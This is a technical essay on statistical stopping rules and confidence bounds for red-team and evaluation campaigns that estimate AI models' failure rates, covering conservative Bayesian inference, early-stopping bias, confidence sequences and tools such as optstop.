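Suppose a task has four steps and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the first step, these results support 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress, they support the same bound, at the same confidence, for only 10 attempts. For a small chance *p* of completing each step and *B* attempts in total, the probability of finishing is roughly *Bp*^4 if failures reset progress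 and (*Bp*)^4/24 if they don't.

Both results assume that the agent is no more likely to complete any step in real use than from the prepared starting point. The tests cannot check this assumption, and an attacker who guides the agent past a difficult step could make it false.

### Testing again after a repair

A developer who finds a failure will often fix it and test again. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied this situation for the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The requirement was 99% confidence that the software fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Meeting it takes 4,603 demands without a failure in an exact test and 4,602 with a flat prior.

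One proposal was to repeat the same test after each repair. This is less strict than it seems, because it ignores the earlier failure as well as the earlier successes. Littlewood and Wright point out that software of any quality will eventually pass if the test is repeated often enough. In the running example, a model at the 1% limit has a 37% chance of producing 299 clean attempts in a row within 1,000 attempts.

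Their first alternative counts every failure and assumes that repairs do not improve the software. If the first failure occurs on demand 1,000, the software must complete another 5,635 demands without failure to pass. If it occurs on demand 4,602, just before the software would have passed, another 2,033 are required.

Their second alternative requires about 99% probability that the software will handle its next 46 demands. This again takes 4,602 clean demands at first, but one failure raises the total to 9,229, so the second test is longer than the first no matter when the failure occurs. Littlewood and Wright prefer this rule because a regulator needs to know how the software will perform, which a bound on its failure rate doesn't directly show. Neither rule allows for a repair that makes the software worse.

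Restarting the count for each version of an AI model avoids this last problem, but each new version adds another chance of a false clearance. A team could require 40 to 1 for the first version and double the requirement with each new version, which keeps the total chance of a false clearance below 5%.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

When few failures occur, small differences between priors lead to very different clearance rules, and testers can rarely justify a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few beliefs they can defend, such as "we are 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 0.2%". Of the priors that fit these beliefs, the method uses the one that gives the claim the least support. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), Bishop and colleagues introduced the idea in 2011.

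Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, derive the worst prior for a claim about the failure rate. Let *θ* be the testers' confidence that the rate is at most 0.2%. If there are no failures, the worst prior puts probability *θ* on exactly 0.2% and the rest just above the 1% limit. The odds that the model meets the limit are then

*θ*/(1 − *θ*) × (0.998/0.99)^*n*.

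The second factor is the evidence from the bet on a 0.2% failure rate, so the method multiplies the testers' prior odds by the e-process. The third column of the table gives the chance that a model with a failure rate of exactly 1% produces the required clean record.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.2% | Clean attempts to clear at 95% | Chance of that record at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 639 | 0.2% |
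| 50% | 366 | 2.5% |
| 90% | 93 | 39% |

The method is conservative only about the parts of the prior that the testers don't specify. It uses their stated confidence as given, and when that confidence is 90%, the method is much more lenient than the Beta(1, 99) prior. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers, a standard calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality. Conservative Bayesian inference requires 69 million if the assessor is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if the assessor is only 10% sure.

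#### What one failure costs

A failure makes the method much stricter because it changes the worst prior. That prior now puts the favourable probability on the lowest rate the testers consider possible, where a failure is least likely. Suppose the testers are 50% sure that the rate is at most 0.2% and certain that it is at least 0.01%. One failure then raises the requirement from 366 attempts to 760, and two raise it to 1,224, which exceeds the campaign's maximum. If the testers set no lower bound, a single failure permanently rules out clearance, as it does for the all-or-nothing bet.

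Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, reworked Littlewood and Wright's reactor example with weaker assumptions about the prior. They kept only the probabilities that the flat prior assigns to three ranges of failure rates, divided at one in a million and one in 10,000. The number of failure-free demands needed to support the claim about the next 46 demands rose from 4,602 to 46,861. With one failure, the total number of demands needed rose from 9,229 to 52,320. If the upper dividing point is above about 2 in 10,000, no amount of testing can support the claim after one failure.

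Zhao and colleagues also examine how much an earlier version's record can reduce the testing a new version needs. Suppose a car has driven the required 69 million miles and the manufacturer updates it. An assessor who is 99% sure that the new version is no worse needs another 19 million miles without a fatality, while one who is 80% sure needs 170 million. The second figure is higher than the original car's because the confidence that justified the short first test does not carry over fully to the new version. AI developers who update a model every few weeks would need strong reasons to believe that an update did no harm before the previous version's clearance could save them much testing.

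#### When a long clean record lowers confidence

Salako and Zhao also consider test results that depend on one another. In one example, an assessor starts out 75% sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and wants to show that it fails less than once in 10,000. If the assessor allows for positive dependence between results, confidence rises at first and then falls as clean results accumulate. A very long clean record becomes easier to explain by tests that were too easy, or by a checking procedure that misses failures, than by a system that is merely very reliable.

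Confidence does not collapse in this way if the system may be perfect, but it still has a ceiling. With probability *θ* that the system never fails, probability *φ* that results are positively dependent, and a limit *b*, confidence in the worst case approaches

*θ* / (*θ* + (1 − *b*)*φ*).

For a 1% limit and a 50% chance that the model never fails, this reaches 95% only if *φ* is below about 2.7%. Few red teams could be that sure their attempts are independent, and a 50% chance of never failing is generous for a language model.

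A few isolated failures can give more confidence than none, because they are evidence that the results do not all depend on one hidden cause. They also show that the tests can provoke a failure and that the judge can recognise it. A red team that has run many tests without a failure could use a positive control to check both the tests and the judge.

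## Estimating the failure rate after an early stop

Stopping a red-team campaign at an alarm tends to inflate the estimated failure rate, even when the verdict is correct, because the alarm often comes just after an unlucky run of failures. Developers use this estimate to decide how urgent a repair is and whether a new version has improved.

The distortion is extreme when testers stop at the first failure and report one divided by the number of attempts. If the true rate is *p*, the first failure comes on attempt *n* with probability *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1). The average reported rate is the sum over all *n* of

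(1/*n*) × *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1),

which equals

*p*/(1 − *p*) × ln(1/*p*).

If a campaign stops at its first failure and reports one divided by the number of attempts, a true failure rate of 1% gives an average reported rate of 0.0101 × 4.605, or 4.7%. A few very short campaigns cause most of the error. A failure on the second attempt gives a reported rate of 50%, and very long campaigns can't offset this because a reported rate can't fall below zero. If a team ran many such campaigns and divided the total failures by the total attempts, it would get about 1%, because the first failure takes 100 attempts on average.

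J. B. S. Haldane studied this kind of sampling for counting rare blood cells. In *On a method of estimating frequencies* (1945), he proved that if counting stops at the *m*-th event, on observation *n*, the unbiased estimate of the event's frequency is (*m* − 1)/(*n* − 1). But this estimate is useless when testing stops at the first failure. It is 0% if that failure comes after the first attempt, and it can be unbiased only if it is 100% when the first attempt fails.

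Stopping at a set number of failures is useful for rare events because it roughly fixes the relative error in advance. *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (Haldane, 1945) points out that a count of 1,000 cells gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points for a type that makes up 20% of them, and 0.31 points for a type that makes up 1%. The first figure may be more precise than anyone needs, while the second is almost a third of the rate itself. If testers instead continue until they have seen *m* failures, the standard error is roughly the estimate divided by √*m*, whatever the true rate. Ten failures give a relative error of about 32%, and 100 failures give 10%, but at a rate of 1%, 100 failures take about 10,000 attempts.

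### The posterior mean

A Bayesian team would report the posterior mean, which is 2/(70 + *n*) with the Beta(1, 69) prior and a first failure on attempt *n*. The table compares the average reported failure rates when testers always continue until the first failure.

| True failure rate | Average of 1/*n* | Average posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 4.7% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 8.0% | 1.9% |
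| 3% | 10.8% | 2.1% |

The prior pulls every estimate towards its mean of 1.4%, so the posterior mean is too high for safe models and too low for unsafe ones. It is still calibrated on average over the prior. Among models drawn from that prior whose first failure comes on attempt 10, the true failure rates average 2.5%, which equals the posterior mean.

Kristensen and Parner (2025), in *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation*, examine what this calibration assumes. In their example, an investigator would have stopped halfway if the average had exceeded a threshold. The usual Bayesian analysis, which ignores the stopping rule, treats this threshold as unrelated to the effect under study. If the prior links the two, the posterior mean includes a correction that closely resembles the frequentist one. Red-team testers could create such a link by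 setting a lower alarm threshold for models they already suspect.

They also describe a design that makes the standard update invalid. The investigator collects all the data, finds the point at which the running average was highest, and discards everything after it. A red team would do the same if it ran 1,000 attempts and reported only the results up to the point where the observed failure rate was highest. The cutoff depends on the discarded results, which the reader never sees, so the usual posterior no longer applies.

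### Overestimates after early alarms

The bias is smaller under a rule that requires several failures, but it depends heavily on when the campaign stops. The next table shows this for the five-look version of the running example, with the Beta(1, 69) prior, 95% thresholds, and a model whose true failure rate is 2%.

| Outcome | Share of campaigns | Average observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm at attempt 200 | 21% | 3.4% |
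| Alarm at attempt 400 | 35% | 2.3% |
| Alarm at attempt 600 | 15% | 2.0% |
| Alarm at attempt 800 | 9% | 1.9% |
| Alarm at attempt 1,000 | 9% | 1.7% |
| No alarm | 12% | 1.3% |

Every alarm here is correct, but campaigns that raise one at the first look overestimate the failure rate by 70% on average. Campaigns that pass the first few looks without an alarm tend to underestimate it. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) proves this pattern for a test that stops when results are high. The sample average is biased upwards overall, but downwards in tests that end before crossing the stopping threshold.

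Over all campaigns, the observed rate averages 2.3%, close to the true rate. The posterior mean averages 2.1%, which is closer, but this is partly luck. For a model that fails 5% of the time, the observed rate averages 5.1% and the posterior mean only 4.2%.

Clinical statisticians disagree about how much this matters. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues, 2022) cites some researchers who find no material bias in trials that stop early and others who warn that exaggerated benefits lead to bad treatment decisions. Part of the disagreement is about which trials to average. A reader with a single report of an alarm at attempt 200 should expect the rate to be exaggerated, but an average over many campaigns should include the ones that stopped early, because the average observed rate in those that reached attempt 1,000 was only 1.5%.

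Robertson and colleagues also quote the FDA's warning that the bias extends to any outcome correlated with the one that determines stopping. If a red team stops after a run of failures of all kinds, its estimate of the failure rate for the most dangerous kind will probably also be too high.

Stricter early thresholds trigger fewer early alarms, but those alarms exaggerate the failure rate more. *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022) found that posterior medians were too high in trials that stopped at a constant 99% threshold, and cites earlier work in which stricter rules led to greater exaggeration in the trials that crossed them. In the running example, requiring eight failures instead of six at attempt 200 reduces the share of campaigns that stop there from 21% to 5% but raises their average observed failure rate from 3.4% to 4.3%. Taking the first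 look later reduces the bias. In simulations for *On the sample mean after a group sequential trial* (2017), the bias for normally distributed data shrank with the square root of the number of observations at the first look.

The simplest way to avoid bias is to keep testing after the alarm. If the team always completes its 1,000 attempts, failures divided by attempts is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, regardless of when the alarm came. A team that can't run that many can instead run a fixed number of new attempts after the alarm and estimate the rate from those alone.

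### Building a confidence sequence

An ordinary 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is valid only if the number of attempts was fixed in advance. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each attempt, with at least a 95% probability that every interval contains the true rate. Testers can therefore stop whenever they like and report the current interval, which has at most a 5% chance of missing the true rate.

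Testers can use e-processes to build a confidence interval for the failure rate that remains valid if they stop early. For every candidate rate, they keep an e-process, which is a running measure of the evidence against that rate. After each attempt, they discard the candidates against which the evidence has reached 20 to 1 and report the range of those that remain. By Ville's inequality, the evidence against the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 to 1, so the probability that every reported interval contains the true rate is at least 95%.

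For yes-or-no results, the evidence against *m* can be a Bayes factor that compares an average over a prior with the single rate *m*:

(average probability of the data over the prior) / (*m*^*k* (1 − *m*)^(*n*−*k*)).

By Bayes' theorem, this equals the prior density at *m* divided by the posterior density at *m*, so a candidate stays in the interval as long as its posterior density is more than a twentieth of its prior density. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) derives one-sided and two-sided boundaries from beta priors this way. A poorly chosen prior widens the intervals but doesn't affect the guarantee.

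The table uses the Beta(1, 69) prior. The middle column gives the exact interval for a single look.

| Record | 95% interval for one planned look | 95% confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 6 failures in 200 | 1.1% to 6.4% | 0.7% to 8.0% |
| 10 failures in 1,000 | 0.5% to 1.8% | 0.3% to 2.2% |
| 0 failures in 1,000 | 0% to 0.4% | 0% to 0.6% |

Six failures in 200 attempts trigger an alarm under the 95% posterior rule, but the confidence sequence still includes rates below the limit. These results are compatible because the posterior rule can raise false alarms more than 5% of the time when the true rate is at the limit, while the confidence sequence has at most a 5% chance of ever excluding the true rate, regardless of the number of looks.

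A team can also base its verdicts on the confidence sequence, raising an alarm when the whole interval is above 1% and clearing the model when the whole interval is below 1%. The chance of any wrong verdict is then at most 5%. But an alarm at attempt 1,000 requires 22 failures instead of 16, and clearing the model requires at least 510 clean attempts instead of 230.

Like other e-processes, the sequence loses its guarantee when testers repeat prompts or the failure rate drifts.

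### Why rare failures need bounds that use the variance

Some confidence intervals are far too wide for a 1% limit. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of results between 0 and 1, gives a 95% interval for a single look with a half-width of

√(ln 40 / (2*n*)).

At 1,000 attempts, the interval's half-width is 4.3 percentage points. With ten failures, the upper end of the interval would be 5.3%. With no failures, a failure rate of 4% would still be possible. Reducing the half-width to one point takes about 18,400 attempts, and confidence sequences of the same type are wider still because they must allow for every look at the data.

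The bound is this wide because it depends only on the number of attempts, so it must cover the worst case. The variance of a yes-or-no result is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest, at 0.25, when the rate is 50%. At a rate of 1%, it is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance and gives a half-width of 1.0 point at 1,000 attempts if the variance is known to be 0.0099. The confidence sequence above adapts to the variance automatically because it uses the exact probability of the data at each candidate rate.

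Red teams often report intervals that assume a fixed sample size. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) uses Wilson intervals, which give 1.13% to 2.45% around its lowest attack success rate, 1.67%, and 11.39% to 14.80% around its highest, 13.00%. These intervals suit a study that fixes the number of attempts beforehand. If a team checked its results repeatedly and stopped early, the intervals would need the same adjustment as any others designed for a single look.

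### Stopping on precision

Testers can avoid most of the bias by stopping when the estimate is precise enough, regardless of which verdict it supports. In a 2013 blog post, *optional stopping in data collection*, the psychologist John Kruschke argues for this rule and compares it to running a political poll until its margin of error is small enough. People would rightly be suspicious of a pollster who continued until one candidate was ahead.

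Kruschke simulated 1,000 sequences of coin flips under each of four stopping rules. Three rules stopped once a p-value, a Bayes factor or a posterior interval led to a decision about whether the coin was fair. The fourth stopped when the 95% posterior interval was narrower than eight percentage points. With a coin that landed heads 65% of the time, the first three rules overestimated the proportion of heads. The fourth did not, but it needed a fairly large sample.

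The rule avoids bias only if the interval's width doesn't depend on the quantity under study. Kruschke notes that the width does depend on that quantity, but noticeably only when the true proportion is extreme. A 1% failure rate is extreme. After a run of clean attempts, the narrowest interval that holds 95% of the posterior starts at zero. If that interval is narrower than one percentage point, at least 95% of the posterior lies below 1%, which is the condition for a clearance.

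Under the Beta(1, 69) prior, a precision rule that stops once the credible interval is less than one percentage point wide will stop after 230 clean attempts, just as the clearance rule does. At a true failure rate of 1%, this happens in 10% of campaigns, and their posterior mean is 0.33%, a third of the true rate. A campaign with the expected ten failures in 1,000 attempts does not stop early, because its interval is still about 1.2 points wide. At low failure rates, the rule is therefore more likely to stop campaigns that happened to see few failures.

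### The optstop tool

Pilditch presents optstop, a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tool that applies a precision rule at two levels. It can stop repeating a single prompt, or stop testing a whole group of prompts, such as all those for one model and task. It stops testing a group when the 97% posterior interval for the group's average score is narrower than a chosen width, five percentage points by default.

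A second criterion, stabilisation, lets a group stop when its interval has almost stopped narrowing. The software fits a straight line to the most recent interval widths and checks whether the slope is close to zero and not getting steeper. Interval width shrinks roughly with the inverse square root of the number of attempts, so it always levels off eventually, but four times as many attempts would still halve it. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, a blog post about the tool, therefore overstates the criterion when it describes stabilisation as the point at which there is nothing more to learn from the data. Pilditch tested this criterion with a slope threshold 100 times looser than the default. The default would not have stopped any of the nine main test settings.

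#### The nine test settings

The main experiment combined three types of score (pass or fail, ratings on a scale, and continuous scores) with low, medium and high performance. Nearly every setting had 200 prompts with ten attempts each. The software ran all roughly 2,000 planned attempts and recorded where it would have stopped, so Pilditch could compare the results at that point with the full results from the same run.

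The savings ranged from 57% to 97%, depending on the type of score. They averaged 95% for continuous scores, 75% for ratings and 73% for pass-or-fail results, which carry the least information per attempt. In the pass-or-fail setting closest to red teaming, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved about 5% of a set of hard maths problems, and the tool would have stopped after 318 attempts.

Pilditch then compared the shortened and full scores prompt by prompt. Six settings met the standard for practical equivalence, and three were undecided. In the maths setting, one of the undecided three, the average difference was 0.7 points, with an interval from −1.0 to 2.5. The pooled difference across all nine settings was only 0.03 points, but a developer with a 1% limit needs to know the error for a single low rate.

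Much of the saving came from planning a larger sample than necessary. When Pilditch drew fixed samples of the same size as the early-stopped runs, their averages were also close to the full results, within 1.7 points for pass-or-fail scores. The tool is useful when the evaluator doesn't know in advance what sample size is sufficient, because it finds one during the run.

#### Rare successes

Early precision can be misleading when successes are rare, as successful attacks are in a red-team campaign. To guard against this, optstop makes its width requirement five times stricter for rates below 1%, so with the default settings the interval must be narrower than one percentage point. It also makes the stabilisation criterion five times stricter.

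Pilditch tested this safeguard on simulated data with a nominal success rate of 1%, in which 0.65% of attempts actually succeeded. Without the safeguard, the tool stopped after 120 attempts and estimated the rate at 2.7%. With a factor of 5, it stopped after 910 attempts and estimated 0.8%. With factors of 10 and 50, it used between 1,590 and 1,920 of the 2,000 available attempts, and the estimate improved only slightly.

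For a red team with a 1% limit, the early estimate of 2.7% would suggest that a model was far above the limit when it was actually below it. The safeguard prevented this error in the simulation, where it applied to any estimate below 10%. The released version applies it only to estimates below 1%. If the software compares the 2.7% estimate with that threshold, the released settings would not have triggered the safeguard. A red team can raise the threshold to 10%, as in the simulation.

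The safeguard applies only to low scores, so the direction of scoring also matters. If a red team records a successful attack as 1, a fairly safe model scores near zero and the safeguard can apply. If the team records a safe response as 1, the same model scores about 99%, and the tool treats it as an easy case in which testing can stop early.

#### The prior for each prompt

For the repeated attempts on a single prompt, optstop uses a prior that depends on the results so far. If the observed success rate after *n* attempts is *p̂*, the prior is a beta distribution with parameters

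max(*γp̂*, 0.5) and max(*γ*(1 − *p̂*), 0.5), where *γ* = 2e^(−*n*/10).

The calculation uses the same results twice, first in the prior and then in the update. After three attempts with no success, the prior is Beta(0.5, 1.48), so the data have already shifted it towards a low rate. Pilditch acknowledges that the usual argument for ignoring the stopping rule doesn't apply to this construction, but argues that the extra influence is negligible by the time an interval is narrow enough to stop. The group-level model has a fixed prior.

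This is reasonable for the default settings. After ten unsuccessful attempts on one prompt, the interval is still about 25 points wide, so a five-point target won't end testing on that prompt. The problem becomes more serious if a red team loosens the target for individual prompts to save money. The team would then abandon some prompts after only a few unsuccessful attempts, and its data would be weighted towards prompts on which an attack had already succeeded.

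The group-level interval has no guaranteed false alarm rate either. Optstop ensures that the interval is narrow, but not that it contains the true rate 97% of the time after optional stopping. In Pilditch's simulation, coverage was well below the nominal level. A red team can use optstop to decide where further attempts would be most informative. Before raising an alarm because the final interval is above 1%, the team should simulate the whole procedure on models with a true failure rate of 1%. AISI suggests trying the tool on completed evaluations, then running it alongside a full evaluation, and only then letting it stop one.

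### Anytime-valid intervals for a fixed set of questions

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, July 2026) presents a method that also stops when an interval is narrow enough, but uses a confidence sequence. The method estimates a new model's average score on a fixed list of questions. It uses earlier models' results to predict how likely the new model is to answer each question correctly, and those predictions help choose the next question.

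One version works as follows. Suppose the list has *N* questions and the evaluator picks question *i* with probability *q*_*i*. The model's result is *Z*, which is 1 or 0, and the prediction for that question was *p̂*_*i*. The estimate from this one result is

Φ = (average prediction) + (*Z* − *p̂*_*i*) / (*N* × *q*_*i*).

The second term corrects the predictions. Averaged over the random choice of question, Φ equals the model's true average score, however bad the predictions are. For every candidate average *m*, the evaluator then multiplies the evidence by

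1 + *λ*(Φ − *m*),

where *λ* is a bet fixed before the result is known and small enough to keep the evidence from becoming negative. If *m* is the true average, the expected multiplier is 1. The interval consists of the candidates against which the evidence is still below 20 to 1.

Poor predictions make the interval shrink more slowly but don't invalidate it. Choosing questions very unevenly also slows the shrinking, because the correction for a question with a tiny chance of selection can be huge, so every bet has to be small. This may explain why picking questions uniformly at random was often as good as the more elaborate rules in Hsu and Shekhar's experiments, where no selection rule was best in every setting.

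Those experiments used simulated answers to 500 questions and stopped at interval widths between 5 and 15 percentage points, which are too wide for checking a 1% limit. The software also checked only 200 or 400 evenly spaced candidate rates between 0% and 100%. Hsu and Shekhar call this shortcut a heuristic and warn that the resulting intervals don't always meet the 95% guarantee. With 200 candidates, the spacing is about half a point, so only two or three lie between 0% and the 1% limit. A red team that only needs an alarm can avoid this problem by testing the 1% value directly and betting only on higher rates.

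| | optstop | Hsu and Shekhar |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping criterion | Posterior interval is narrow or has stabilised | Confidence sequence is narrow |
| Guarantee when testing stops on width | The interval is narrow | The interval is narrow and has at most a 5% chance of missing the true average |
| Effect of a wrong prior or prediction | The interval may miss the true rate too often | Testing takes longer |
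| Questions covered | The tested prompts | The fixed list |
| False alarm limit | None without calibration | 5%, if the evaluator avoids the grid shortcut |

Testers can use optstop to decide when to stop, then report the confidence sequence at that point. The confidence sequence is valid at any stopping time, provided testers draw a new prompt at random for each attempt it includes.
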